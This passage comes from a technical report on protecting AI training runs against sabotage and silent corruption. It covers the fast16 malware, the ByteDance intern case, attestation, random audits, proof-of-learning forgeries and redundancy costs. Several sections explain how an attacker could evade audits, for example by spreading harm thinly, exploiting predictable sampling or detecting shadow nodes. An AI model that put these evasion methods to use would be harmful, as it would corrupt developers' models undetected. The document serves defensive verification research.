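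| Loss and benchmarks | Only large harm | Only large harm | Only large harm, and only if the benchmarks use other software | Only if someone else runs the benchmarks |

### fast16, a precedent from 2005

The clearest known case of someone secretly altering the results of scientific computing is the malware that Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade described in SentinelOne's *fast16* (April 2026). Its components carry build dates from June to August 2005. One of them is a driver, which runs at the core of the operating system. It watched the program files that Windows was loading and, when it recognised certain code, changed that code in memory. The altered program then scaled some of the numbers in its own calculations.

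Kamluk and Guerrero-Saade were unsure which programs the malware targeted and named three candidates. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed one of them, LS-DYNA, and added another, AUTODYN. Engineers use both to simulate crashes and explosions. Symantec found that the tampering began only in full-scale simulations of explosions, once the simulated material passed a density that uranium reaches only when an implosion compresses it. Ordinary jobs, such as simulating a car crash, would have given correct answers. An engineer who tested the software on a small problem with a known answer would have found nothing wrong, and periodic hardware tests have the same weakness.

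In one variant, the malware lowered the reported stress by more as the density rose. According to Symantec, the reduction was about 3% when the density was 3% above the threshold and about 10% when it was 10% above. An earlier independent analysis, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), found the same general pattern, in which the code left values unchanged below one limit, reduced them linearly above it, and held them constant above a second limit. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, said in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that engineers would probably not have noticed a reduction of 1% to 5%.

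Kamluk and Guerrero-Saade point out that repeating the calculation on a separate system would have foiled the sabotage. But the malware copied itself to other Windows machines on the same network, using weak or default administrator passwords. An engineer who checked a suspicious result on the computer in the next room would probably have got the same result. Symantec found that the malware was built to stay inside the network, so a machine outside it would have given the right answer.

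Changing the software might not have helped either. The malware could recognise up to ten builds of the two programs, and its developers added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec's researchers suspect that the users blamed the software and went back to the older version, and that the attackers responded by targeting that version too.

All of that comes from the code, apart from the guess about the users. Its author and target are inferences. The main clue to the author is a file that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017, along with tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The file lists drivers that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, and the entry for fast16 reads "Nothing to see here – carry on". The NSA evidently knew about the driver and wanted its operators to leave it alone, which fits an American author or an ally.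 Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls fast16 almost certainly the work of a state and probably American, while Zero Day suggests the US, Israel or another ally.

The likely target is Iran's nuclear weapons programme. Albright bases this on the timing, the focus on uranium and the access the attackers needed, but he cannot rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. His institute's analysis, reprinted in part in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, more cautiously calls Iran a credible target.

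No public evidence shows what the malware achieved or whether its victims ever found it. Analysts disagree about what the victims were supposed to believe. Albright thinks the false pressure readings led them to believe a working design had failed, so they wasted time fixing it. In Symantec's test, the altered run showed the material compressing more than it really would. Symantec leaves open whether users saw a false success, a false failure or just odd numbers. It notes that an expert might have spotted inconsistencies, because the malware changed some outputs but not the values that depend on them.

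Sabotaging a training run this way would be harder in two respects. The developers of fast16 understood the physics well enough to know which numbers mattered and when, and nobody has published comparable knowledge about training a large model. The operator of a training run can also test the model on real tasks, whereas the users of the simulations may have had no physical experiments to compare them with. Distributing the malicious code would be easier, because fast16 had to spread from machine to machine to make the answers agree, while a training cluster distributes the same software to every host by design.

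### The ByteDance intern

An insider may need far less skill. On 19 October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" (translation published by Futurism) of a research project in its commercial technology team. TechNode (2024) reported that the interference took place that summer and that interns often have critical roles in such projects.

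The South China Morning Post reported claims on social media that the intern was unhappy about the allocation of resources, and had disrupted training on more than 8,000 H100 GPUs and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance called the claims about GPUs and money exaggerated, and said the incident had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models.

Little is public about what the intern did technically or how the company found out, and the detailed versions that circulated online are rumours. According to Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model*, the Chinese news outlet Jiemian reported that ByteDance's machine-learning team had trouble finding the source of the disruption. The company fired the intern in August. If Jiemian is right, engineers could see that training was going badly but struggled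 to trace the cause to a colleague. Rare hardware faults are similarly hard to trace, but here the cause was a person who could presumably watch the investigation.

The case shows that someone with ordinary access to a team's training jobs was willing to sabotage them. It provides no evidence about quiet degradation, since the interference caused delays that people noticed.

### What independence takes

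Two results are independent only if no single person, program or component can alter both. Before counting a second calculation as a check on the first, the operator has to find out whether the two share hardware, software, records or people in charge.

Checking a chip's results on a different kind of chip guards against design flaws, as checking the Pentium against the 486 did. The drawback, as with replay on a different kind of chip, is that the two may round differently. Two brands can also share a supplier. NVIDIA and AMD both rely on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture their main AI chips.

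Software is harder to separate, because copying the cluster's image onto the second machine would also copy any tampering. Two groups can instead compile the same source code on their own machines. If the resulting programs match bit for bit, an attacker could have tampered with them only by reaching both groups, the source code or the compiler they both used.

In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that a compiler can hide a change in the programs it builds, including new versions of itself, while its own source code looks clean. David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler contains no hidden change and gives repeatable output, the final program should be identical to the suspect compiler.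 The unrelated compiler can have other faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same hidden change.

Neither method helps if the tampering is in the source code, so someone has to write a second program from a description of the calculation. Even then, the two programs are less independent than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran a million tests on them. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, apparently because different people make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Operators also can't rebuild the hardware vendor's closed libraries, so they have to trust the vendor or write replacements.

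Computers can also share an administrator password, and fast16 could infect all those that accepted the same one. A cluster has a similar weakness if one account can update both the training software and the software that checks it. Different administrators should control the two kinds of software, and neither should be able to change the other's machines. Requiring a second person to approve changes to the shared image would stop a lone insider from altering it, but not an attacker who has stolen both people's accounts.

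Records need protection because a replay is only as good as the record it is compared with. A common method is to chain them together:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, recordₜ)

Here H is a cryptographic hash, a checksum designed so that nobody can find two inputs with the same result. Each hₜ depends on every record up to step t, so changing an old record changes all the later hashes. An attacker who controls the machine that holds the log can recompute them, so each new hash must go promptly to a machine the attacker can't reach. At 32 bytes per hash, 10,000 GPUs would send 320 kilobytes per step.

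The chain shows that nobody has changed the records since they were logged, but a compromised host can log a false result from the start. As in ReplayAudit, the host must do so before it learns whether anyone will recheck that step.

### What measured boot and attestation can prove

Measured boot uses the same kind of chain to record how a computer starts. Each stage of start-up hashes the next stage's code before running it and adds the hash to a register in a separate security chip. Software can extend the chain but can't set the register to a value of its choice. In remote attestation, another machine sends the computer a fresh random number, which prevents it from reusing an old answer. The security chip signs that number together with the register's contents, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. Some recent data-centre GPUs can similarly sign measurements of their own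 firmware.

A valid attestation answer is good evidence that a genuine chip produced it and that the machine started with exactly the software on the operator's approved list. That would make it hard for a technician to change one host's operating system unnoticed. Attestation might also have exposed fast16, whose driver loaded at start-up, if the measurements had covered drivers and someone had compared them with an approved list. Checking the simulation program's file would not have been enough, because the malware changed the program only in memory.

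The measurements describe code when it loads, so the register stays the same if someone later exploits a bug to change that code in memory. The operator also has to measure the training code and the GPU kernels, which usually load after start-up, with the job. Attestation doesn't test the arithmetic, so a GPU with a defect or a hardware Trojan can sign a correct measurement of its firmware and then multiply two matrices wrongly. Someone with physical access who extracts the signing key can produce valid answers for a machine running any software.

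Attestation also can't detect tampering that happened before the operator approved the image. The approved list would then contain the tampered version's hash, so every compromised host would pass and a host running the clean version would fail. The list should therefore contain only hashes of software that separate groups have each built from source with matching results.

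## Random audits on separate hardware

In a random audit, the operator recomputes a randomly chosen part of the run on separate hardware and compares the results. Unlike attestation, which can show which software a machine started with, this tests the arithmetic. The operator chooses the part after the work is done, so an attacker can't compute correctly for that part alone.

### Record first, choose later

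During each training step, every machine saves the inputs to its work and sends a hash of its output to a log that it can't change. After all the hashes are logged, the operator picks a random fraction f of the work. The machines hand over the saved inputs for that part and delete the rest. Separate hardware repeats the selected work and hashes its own result. If the software is deterministic, any difference between the two hashes means something went wrong.

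The hashes need to be logged before the operator chooses which results to audit, because an attacker can easily produce a correct result afterwards. Suppose an attacker corrupts 1,000 pieces of work, and the operator then asks for the results of numbers 17 and 402. If no hashes have been logged, the attacker can redo those two properly, submit the correct hashes and pass. If the log already holds the hashes of all 1,000 wrong results, both will fail the audit.

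The logged hash must also match what the machine sent. The receiving machine can log a hash of what arrived, and the check on totals before and after the all-reduce covers the gradients. In *SciCheck*, a proposal for verifying the training of scientific models, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out a similar gap between consecutive stretches of training. Unless the end of each stretch matches the start of the next, a cheat could offer one run for audit and deliver the model from another. Comparing the hashes closes this gap at every step, without sampling.

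The choice of which work to audit has to be unpredictable as well as late. If the random seed depended only on the records, an attacker could change a harmless detail and recalculate the seed until the audit missed the corrupted work. In ReplayAudit, Xia and colleagues derive the seed from the finished records and a random number that a public service releases after the training company has sealed the records. Their prototype generates the number locally instead. An operator auditing its own cluster could also generate the number itself, on a machine that the cluster can't reach.

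A machine might also fail to produce the saved inputs, and the attacker could blame a broken disk. The operator should count missing inputs as a failed audit. Otherwise, attackers will delete the inputs whenever the audit selects a computation they corrupted.

### The chance of catching corrupted work

Call each separately chosen piece of work a unit. If the operator audits every unit with probability f, a corrupted unit escapes with probability 1 − f. If there are k corrupted units, they all escape with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is

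1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

This assumes that the audit recognises any corrupted unit it recomputes.

| Corrupted units | Audit 0.1% | Audit 1% | Audit 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 26% | 95.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, an audit of a random fraction f of units has a 95% chance of catching at least one corrupted unit once 3/f units are corrupted, whatever their share of the run. If a unit is one chip's work in one step, a run of a million steps on 10,000 GPUs has 10 billion units, and a 1% audit would probably catch an attacker who corrupted 300 of them. A tampered chip that erred at every step would corrupt that many in 300 steps.

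The result is different when the number of audits doesn't grow with the run. Nguyen and colleagues check ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each, so the chance of missing a cheat is at most (1 − s)¹⁰, where s is the share of the run that is false. They tested this on small networks, with at most about 500,000 weights, by skipping part of the training and inventing the records for it. When 10% of the run was false, they accepted 31% to 47% of the cheating runs, depending on the network, against a predicted maximum of 35%. Most of the excess came from unlucky draws of segments. When 30% was false, they accepted 2% to 4%, close to the predicted 3%, and when half was false, they accepted none.

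A random audit doesn't keep wrong results out of the weights. When f = 1% of units are audited, an average of 99 corrupted units get through before one is caught. The operator then has to replay the suspect machine's earlier work from old checkpoints to find out when the corruption began.

### Choosing the unit

To repeat one chip's work in one step, the auditor needs that chip's part of the weights, its input text, its random seeds and everything that other chips sent it during the step. Under tensor parallelism, chips constantly exchange large messages that would be slow to save, so it is simpler to treat the whole group of chips that processes one share of the batch as a single unit.

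The made-up layout of 2,048 GPUs has 128 such groups of 16 GPUs each. The operator could add another group of 16 that receives the same weights as the others. After all 128 groups have logged their hashes, the extra group would repeat the work of one of them, chosen at random. It would run a step behind and audit about 0.8% of the forward and backward passes. This resembles giving two replicas the same batch, except that nobody can tell which group will be checked until the hashes are logged, when it is too late for that group to compute correctly.

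The optimizer update needs separate treatment because an error there goes into the weights without being averaged. The update takes little arithmetic, so an operator could recompute every one, but moving the gradients and optimizer state to other machines would take a lot of network capacity.

A unit can also cover many steps, which saves time because the auditor loads a checkpoint once and then replays everything up to the next one. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the savings in *OVIG*, another system for checking outsourced fine-tuning. Auditing 1% of a run one step at a time raised the total computing to 8.2 times that of unverified training, because the system had to save, hash, load and verify so many checkpoints. Auditing the same 1% in blocks of 2,000 steps raised it to only 1.03 times.

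But long blocks make a short attack much harder to catch. Suppose an attacker corrupts 100 consecutive steps and the operator audits 5% of the run. If the operator selects steps individually, the chance of catching the attack is 99.4%. With blocks of 2,000 steps, all 100 corrupted steps usually fall in one block, and the chance is about 5%. An extra group that follows the run avoids this tradeoff because it already holds the current weights and doesn't need to load a checkpoint.

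### Harm that is spread out and harm that is concentrated

As the earlier slow-shift calculation showed, an attacker can hide a fixed amount of harm from the loss curve by spreading it over more steps, but this also gives the auditor more corrupted units to find. The table below uses the same total harm of 100 and noise of 1 per step, and assumes one corrupted unit per step and a 1% audit.

| Steps corrupted | Chance of an alarm from monitoring | Chance of a catch by audit |
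|---|---|---|
| 10 | Almost 100% | 9.6% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 1,000 | About 56% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | About 2% | Over 99.9% |

Each check is strong where the other is weak. As before, monitoring alone limits hidden harm to 3σ√n over n steps, which is 3,000 for a million steps if σ = 1. Audits limit n. An attacker who wants at least a one-in-three chance of escaping them can corrupt only about 1/f units. Putting n = 1/f into the formula gives a maximum hidden harm of

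3σ / √f

With a 1% audit that is 30, however long the run lasts. Quadrupling the audit rate would halve it.

Audits also make it less important to know the healthy loss curve precisely. Suppose the operator's expected loss is 0.01 too high at every step. Over a million steps, this error raises the harm an attacker can hide from monitoring alone from 3,000 to 13,000, but over 100 steps, which is about all the audits would allow, the harm rises only from 30 to 31.

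These figures come from a crude model in which harm adds up and the monitored quantity reflects all of it. Targeted harm may not affect that quantity at all. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, for 10,000 steps. For each of ten chosen inputs, they manipulated 100 of the steps to make the model give a particular wrong answer to it. All ten attempts succeeded, while the model's overall accuracy rose by 0.02 percentage points, so monitoring would have missed them. A 1% audit of single steps would have had a 63% chance of including at least one of the 100 steps manipulated for any one input, and would almost certainly have included at least one of those manipulated across all ten.

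Monitoring can also help to decide which steps to audit. Xia and colleagues rank training steps by how unusual their loss and update size are, and sample more heavily from the top. In records from fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights, the top group contained 9 of the 15 steps in which they had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update. In timed audits of a model with 1.5 billion weights, the ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases where it picked out altered learning rates. When it missed the skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer than uniform sampling to reach the same detection rate.

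An attacker who controls the reported numbers can make every step look ordinary. Nguyen and colleagues tested statistical detectors on invented records that copied genuine statistics. Given one invented record and one honest one, the detectors ranked the invented record as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The operator should therefore audit every unit at some minimum random rate and use unusual measurements only to add more audits.

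Sampling rules designed for accidental faults can be predictable. *Orthrus* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeats a sample of the operations in cloud applications on a second processor core. In tests, it caught 87% of injected errors with one core set aside for checking and 96% with four. Its sampler favours operations that it hasn't checked recently, because a faulty core tends to repeat its errors in the same operation. An attacker who knew this rule could wait until an operation had passed a check and then corrupt later runs of it.

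### When the bits don't match

An exact comparison fails if the audit hardware rounds differently from the cluster or if the software isn't deterministic. Researchers have tried to remove these differences or to allow for them.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) takes the first approach. The trainer logs how it rounded the intermediate results, and the auditor follows the log while replaying the run, so that different GPUs reach the same bits. "Optimistic" means that everyone accepts the result unless an audit finds a discrepancy. The log covers the whole calculation, even when only some of the weights are being trained. In Su and colleagues' comparison, this method added 4.75 times as much computing as theirs and needed more than 1,000 times as much storage.

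*Verde* (2025), from Gensyn, uses a library of operations called RepOps that give the same result on different hardware. Several trainers run the whole job, and if their answers differ, a referee can find the first disagreement. It compares their records halfway through the run, then halfway through the half that contains the disagreement, and so on. For a million steps this takes about 20 comparisons, after which the referee has very little to recompute.

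This leaves the referee little work, but every trainer repeats the full run, so it takes much more compute than a 1% audit. At least one trainer must also be honest. Verde's developers warn that trainers who rent from the same data centre could suffer related faults.

The other approach is to accept small differences. The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) recomputes blocks of the training run inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of isolated processor that Tramèr and Boneh used for their checks. It requires the hashes of the stored data to match exactly but allows for rounding differences in the recomputed numbers. Each block depends only on the saved states at its edges, so separate machines can check many blocks at the same time. If each block fits on one machine, the audit hardware doesn't need the fast connections of a training cluster.

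### Proof-of-learning and how it was broken

The best-studied audit scheme with a tolerance is *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). It was meant to let people prove that they had trained a model themselves, for example in a dispute over a stolen one. The trainer keeps a log of regular checkpoints, the data used between them and the settings. A verifier starts from one logged checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and accepts if

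d(W, W′) ≤ δ

where W is the logged checkpoint, W′ is the recomputed one, d measures the distance between them and δ is the tolerance. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the verifier sets δ above the error from rounding and other small random effects, and far below the distance between two independently trained models.

The scheme lets a forger supply the data in the log as well as the checkpoints, and *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed how to exploit this. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to mislead a model. A forger can use similar methods to alter training data until a step on it ends within the tolerance of any checkpoint the forger chooses. Nguyen and colleagues report that such forged logs can take less computing than honest training. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) relies on a related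 weakness. Different data can produce almost the same update, so a log can pass even though it lists data that the trainer never used.

The original verification procedure also checks the largest updates in each pass through the data. This makes sense if forgers fake large updates, but a forger who knows the rule can compute the largest updates honestly and fake the rest. Checking randomly chosen updates removes this weakness.

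A saboteur inside a company's cluster has less freedom than these forgers. The operator fixes the data and its order in advance, so the saboteur can't choose data to fit a false result, but they can still make changes small enough to fall within the tolerance.

Su and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the checking rule and added to the gradient the largest push toward a chosen wrong answer that would still pass the check. The table shows how often this changed Qwen3-4B's answer when the check measured the distance between weights, in the style of proof-of-learning.

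| Steps between checkpoints | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 400 | 31% |
| 2,000 | 100% |

Rounding differences build up between checkpoints even without an attack, so checking a longer stretch requires a looser tolerance. On an image-recognition network, the same check failed even at a single step, with 60% of attacks succeeding.

Their own check instead compares the gradients that the logged and recomputed weights give on the same batch. It examines the whole distribution of differences, so large errors in a few entries aren't averaged away. They set the tolerance from honest runs on ten GPU models, then tripled it. No attack on the three networks tested succeeded at any of these lengths.

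That result covers only the blocks the auditors open, and the attacks lasted 100 steps. In the main experiment on Qwen3-4B, the median attack closed about 0.0014% of the gap between the right answer and the wrong one. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, a million steps would close about 14% of the gap. A tolerance this tight therefore looks fairly safe against this attack, although an attack lasting a whole large run might behave differently.

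To discourage cheating, Su and colleagues also require the training company to pay a deposit, which it loses if it fails an audit. By their formula, if the chance of detection is 5% and the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, the deposit has to be about 21 times what a successful attack is worth to the cheater. This could deter a company trying to save on computing, but a state that wants to delay a rival may be willing to lose almost any deposit.

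### Audits in real clusters and on larger models

The published scheme closest to a production audit comes from Meta, which lists it among the methods it uses to deal with silent corruption in training. Spare machines called shadow nodes repeat training steps at random iterations, starting from the same checkpoint as the live machines. If the results differ, training halts. Meta then investigates only the machines that disagree, while the rest continue with replacements. Meta says the scheme requires significant changes to the algorithms, more data movement and more infrastructure. It doesn't say how often the shadow nodes run, how many errors they have caught or how large the models were.

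Meta built this system for accidental faults and describes no stage at which the live machines finalize their records before learning that a step is being shadowed. If software on a live machine could detect the shadow nodes copying the checkpoint, it could compute that step correctly.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, replay a random 1% of updates while training continues. Their system also records a short fingerprint at every step, made from weighted sums of the model's weights. Anyone who alters the weights between steps must change a great many of them to keep the fingerprint the same. In a test on a model with 100 million weights, they searched for alterations that would preserve the fingerprint, and detected every one that meaningfully changed the model's output. On a model with 2.02 billion weights, split across two GPUs, the whole system slowed each step by at most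 19%.

The replay was meant to stop researchers from lying about their training data. It runs on the GPUs doing the training, so it would miss a tampered chip that repeats its error. It also depends on a protected checking program that the trainer can't forge. An operator worried about sabotage would have to run the replay on other machines.

| Scheme | What it recomputes | Largest published test |
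|---|---|---|
| Meta's shadow nodes | Steps at random iterations | No size given |
| Xia and colleagues | Random steps, after training ends | Full audit of fine-tuning at 7 billion weights, replay alone at up to 14 billion |
| Liu and Sharma | 1% of updates, during training | 2.02 billion weights |
| Su and colleagues | Random blocks, after training ends | Fine-tuning 24.9 million of the 4 billion weights in Qwen3-4B, in the test of running costs |
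| Nguyen and colleagues | Ten segments of 50 steps | About 500,000 weights |

The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights. Xia and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged, so their saved states were much smaller than those of a full training run. The detection formula doesn't depend on model size, but saving inputs and reproducing the messages of thousands of chips gets harder as models grow.

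Researchers have also proposed using audits to enforce international rules on AI. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes logging snapshots of the weights during training, so that an inspector could later ask the developer for the data and settings that reproduce each snapshot. Because the developer is the suspect and probably won't want to reveal its data or weights, the inspector has to check them without seeing them. An operator auditing its own cluster can see both, and the same records might later help it convince outsiders that a run was clean.

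### Where an attacker can still get through

Random audits are unlikely to catch a few well-placed corruptions. If ten units are corrupted, a 1% audit misses all of them about 90% of the time. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, audits would have caught an attacker who tampered with only one segment between 1.5% and 12% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching a single corrupted unit, an operator would have to recompute 95% of the run.

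The argument for sampling therefore holds only if a few corrupted units cannot do much harm. That is plausible for the forward and backward passes, where averaging dilutes each worker's error and clipping limits the step. It is much less plausible for the optimizer update and for weights held in memory or storage, where a single change takes full effect. The operator should recompute every update or compare it across replicas, and check the hashes of stored weights every time a machine reads them.

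The attacker will also choose which workers to corrupt. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) describes an earlier scheme, DETOX, which gives each piece of the gradient to several workers and takes a vote. Its guarantees depended on the bad workers being in random positions, and simple attacks defeated it when the attacker chose the positions. One of the paper's own schemes reshuffles the assignments at random in every step. In experiments against weaker attackers, who collude little and change only every few steps, it identified all the bad workers within about five steps.

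Recomputation can't expose tampering that both runs share, so the audit machines need separately built software. They should also fetch each batch from their own copy of the approved dataset. Harmful text that was already in the dataset when the operator approved it will still pass, and Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from what their system covers.

Finally, an attacker who learns the audit choices in advance can avoid the audits completely, and even a partial leak can be enough. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a fixed number of choices is revealed one epoch (one pass through the data) at a time, a trainer who has seen them all knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. They suggest deciding on each segment independently, so that past choices don't help predict later ones. The audit machines can also leak information. If they load weights or reserve network capacity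 only for the steps they will check, a compromised host may notice. They should therefore do the same preparation for every step and be told which unit to recompute only after the hashes are in.

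## What stronger redundancy costs

The published overhead of protecting a training run ranges from under 0.01% of its computing to 200%. The low-overhead methods use the GPUs already doing the training. For example, *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) runs every operation twice and slows training by only 3% to 14%. Repeating the work on other machines adds much more overhead, but it is the only way to expose a chip or host that can falsify its own checks.

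### Measured overheads

The table gives extra running time unless it says otherwise. It includes figures from earlier sections where a team measured them.

| Protection | Extra cost | Scale and conditions | What does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | Under 0.01% | ByteDance's production jobs | Nothing, but it makes exact comparison possible |
| AEGIS, checksums on a sample | 0.86% | Production jobs of about 10,000 GPUs | The same GPU |
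| AEGIS, row sums only, which don't fully cover the weights' gradients | Up to 2.1% | Models of 70 and 268 billion weights, up to 1,024 GPUs | The same GPU |
| AEGIS, row and column sums | Up to 2.6% | As above | The same GPU |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% and 6.76% | Models of about 1 billion and 0.6 billion weights, six GPUs | Mostly the same GPU |
| SDCHunter | 1.1% to 3.9%, only during diagnosis | Models of 50 and 150 billion weights, 128 and 512 GPUs | Other copies of the model |
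| SpareTrain, every operation twice | 3% to 14% | Up to 32 GPUs | The same GPU |
| Liu and Sharma, 1% replay with fingerprints | Up to 19% | 2 billion weights, two GPUs | The same GPUs |
| Su and colleagues, 1% audit in long blocks | 3% more computing | Fine-tuning a model of 4 billion weights | Separate hardware |
| Median instead of the average | About 57% more workers for equally low noise | Theory, not a measurement | The other workers |
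| Duplication on separate machines | 100% more computing | By definition | Separate hardware |
| Triplication with voting | 200% more computing | By definition | Separate hardware |

These percentages are hard to compare because the models and software differ. *TrainSDC* reports that ATTNChecker, an earlier checksum method for attention, added 7.65% overhead on the Llama model and 36.7% on the smaller Qwen3. In the same tests, the alarm for harmful updates that Altenbernd and colleagues describe as lightweight added 12.1% and 11.2%. Results from six GPUs are therefore a poor guide to the overhead in a large run.

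The AEGIS figures are a better guide. Lei and colleagues found that the overhead hardly changed between 128 and 1,024 GPUs. It rose roughly in proportion to the share of multiplications checked, so an operator can control the overhead by choosing what share to check.

### A hypothetical run of 120 million GPU-hours

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 GPUs for 50 days, which is 100,000 × 50 × 24 = 120 million GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs $240 million. Suppose also that the run takes a million steps and the model has 400 billion weights.

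A 1% audit would take 1.2 million GPU-hours, or 1,000 extra GPUs for the whole run. The table compares this with other audit rates and full duplication. A unit is a separately chosen piece of work.

| Share recomputed | Extra GPU-hours | Extra time on the same cluster | Corrupted units needed for a 95% chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 120,000 | About 1 hour | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 1.2 million | 12 hours | About 300 |
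| 10% | 12 million | 5 days | About 30 |
| 100% (duplication) | 120 million | 50 days | 1 |
| 200% (triplication) | 240 million | 100 days | 1, and a majority shows which copy is wrong |

Halving the number of corrupted units that can go undetected doubles the cost. Duplication on the same cluster also delays the model by 50 days, as long as it would take to repeat a run that a saboteur had completely ruined. Avoiding the delay requires a second cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

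A combination of lighter checks adds far less overhead. AEGIS with row and column sums adds at most 2.6%, a random audit adds 1%, and recomputing every optimizer update would add less than 1% if the update is as small a part of the training step as it is at Poolside. If these overheads add up, the total is under 5%, or about 5.5 million GPU-hours.

### Why duplication is sometimes cheap

SpareTrain keeps the overhead of duplication low in two ways. Like AEGIS, it compares recomputed activations with the originals. It also moves much of the remaining duplicate work into time the GPU would otherwise spend waiting for data from other GPUs.

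In one test by Park and colleagues, unprotected training processed 346 tokens per second. Simple duplication on the same GPUs reduced this to 226, and SpareTrain reached 299. Simple duplication made the run about 53% longer rather than 100%, because it doubled the arithmetic but not the time spent waiting. An operator who doesn't already recompute activations would see more overhead than SpareTrain's 3% to 14%, because the unprotected runs in the comparison already recomputed them.

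A tampered chip or program can still repeat its error in both results. Running the second copy on another machine with independent software prevents this, but then the operator can no longer use the idle time of the GPUs being checked.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* gives the usual rule that detecting an error takes two copies and correcting it takes three. The third copy needn't run all the time. Tremodeux, Benoit and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, analyse a scheme that runs each stretch of work twice and repeats it only until two results agree. The expected time for a stretch of M steps is

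(M + C) + (2/q − 1) × (R + M + C)

where C is the time to save a checkpoint, R is the time to reload one and q is the chance that a stretch runs without an error. In the hypothetical run, ByteDance's rate of incidents would produce about 62 silent corruptions. With stretches of 100 steps, q is about 99.4%. Ignoring the time for checkpoints, the scheme costs about 101% extra, compared with 200% for triplication.

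The scheme assumes that two different errors never give the same wrong result, but an attacker who can corrupt both copies can make their wrong results match. An attacker who only wants to delay the run can repeatedly corrupt one copy, forcing many repetitions. Running three copies would let the run continue despite the corrupted one, provided the other two were correct.

Very large clusters may use redundancy anyway because machines crash so often. *SPARe* (2026) describes a training system for 100,000 GPUs or more in which groups of machines hold overlapping shares of the data, so that training can continue when some of them fail. It reports a computing overhead of two to three times. If such a system computed the same share on two groups, comparing their gradients would add little overhead. But SPARe deals with machines that stop, and does not check for wrong results.

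### What the percentages leave out

An auditor needs the inputs to the work it repeats. Hashes take little space, and at 32 bytes per GPU per step, they would total 3.2 terabytes for the hypothetical run. Intermediate results are a much bigger problem. When Zheng and colleagues tried copying every intermediate result out of the GPUs to compare them, training slowed by a factor of more than 1,600, because GPU memory was too small to hold the copies and the GPU often had to wait while they moved to the host's memory. The slowdown is another reason to audit a whole group of chips as one unit.

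The audit machines also have to keep up with changes to the weights. The summed gradient for 400 billion weights is 800 gigabytes at two bytes per number. At one step every 4.3 seconds, sending it takes about 185 gigabytes per second, or roughly the capacity of four 400-gigabit network links. This is a small share of the cluster's network bandwidth, but the receiving machines need enough links and memory to take it in.

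*Checkmate*, a system for saving checkpoints, has the network deliver a copy of the gradients to a separate cluster of CPUs, which applies them to its own copy of the model. Training ran about as fast as it did without checkpoints. The developers built Checkmate for recovery from crashes in data-parallel training, but the CPU cluster also repeats every weight update on different hardware. An operator could compare its weights with the GPUs' weights, provided both kinds of chip round in the same way. The comparison would not catch a gradient that was already wrong, because both copies of the model would apply it.

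Checks also take up GPU memory, which is usually almost full. AEGIS needs little, because it saves only a small part of each suspicious multiplication. SpareTrain must keep an operation's inputs until it repeats that operation, and when memory runs short it repeats some operations immediately, which slows training. If an operator makes room by using smaller batches, the measured overhead may not include the effect.

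Nobody seems to have published how much work it takes to maintain two independent software builds. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* reports 9,582 manual restarts to change code or data in three months, across all the company's training jobs. Whenever such a change affects the arithmetic, engineers would have to make it in both builds and confirm that the results still match. The independent build may also be slower than the hardware vendor's tuned libraries. If it ran at half the speed, using it to audit 1% of the training would take 2% more computing.

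### Work thrown away when corruption is found late

The longer corruption goes unnoticed, the more work the operator has to discard. Suppose corruption always comes to light within D steps and the operator saves a checkpoint every M steps. A recent checkpoint may contain corruption that nobody has found yet, so the operator needs one from more than D steps ago. Tremodeux and colleagues calculate how many checkpoints to keep:

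k = ⌈(D − 1) / M⌉ + 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. After an alarm, the operator returns to the oldest of the k checkpoints and repeats up to k × M steps. If D is 11 and M is 5, for example, the operator keeps three checkpoints and repeats up to 15 steps.

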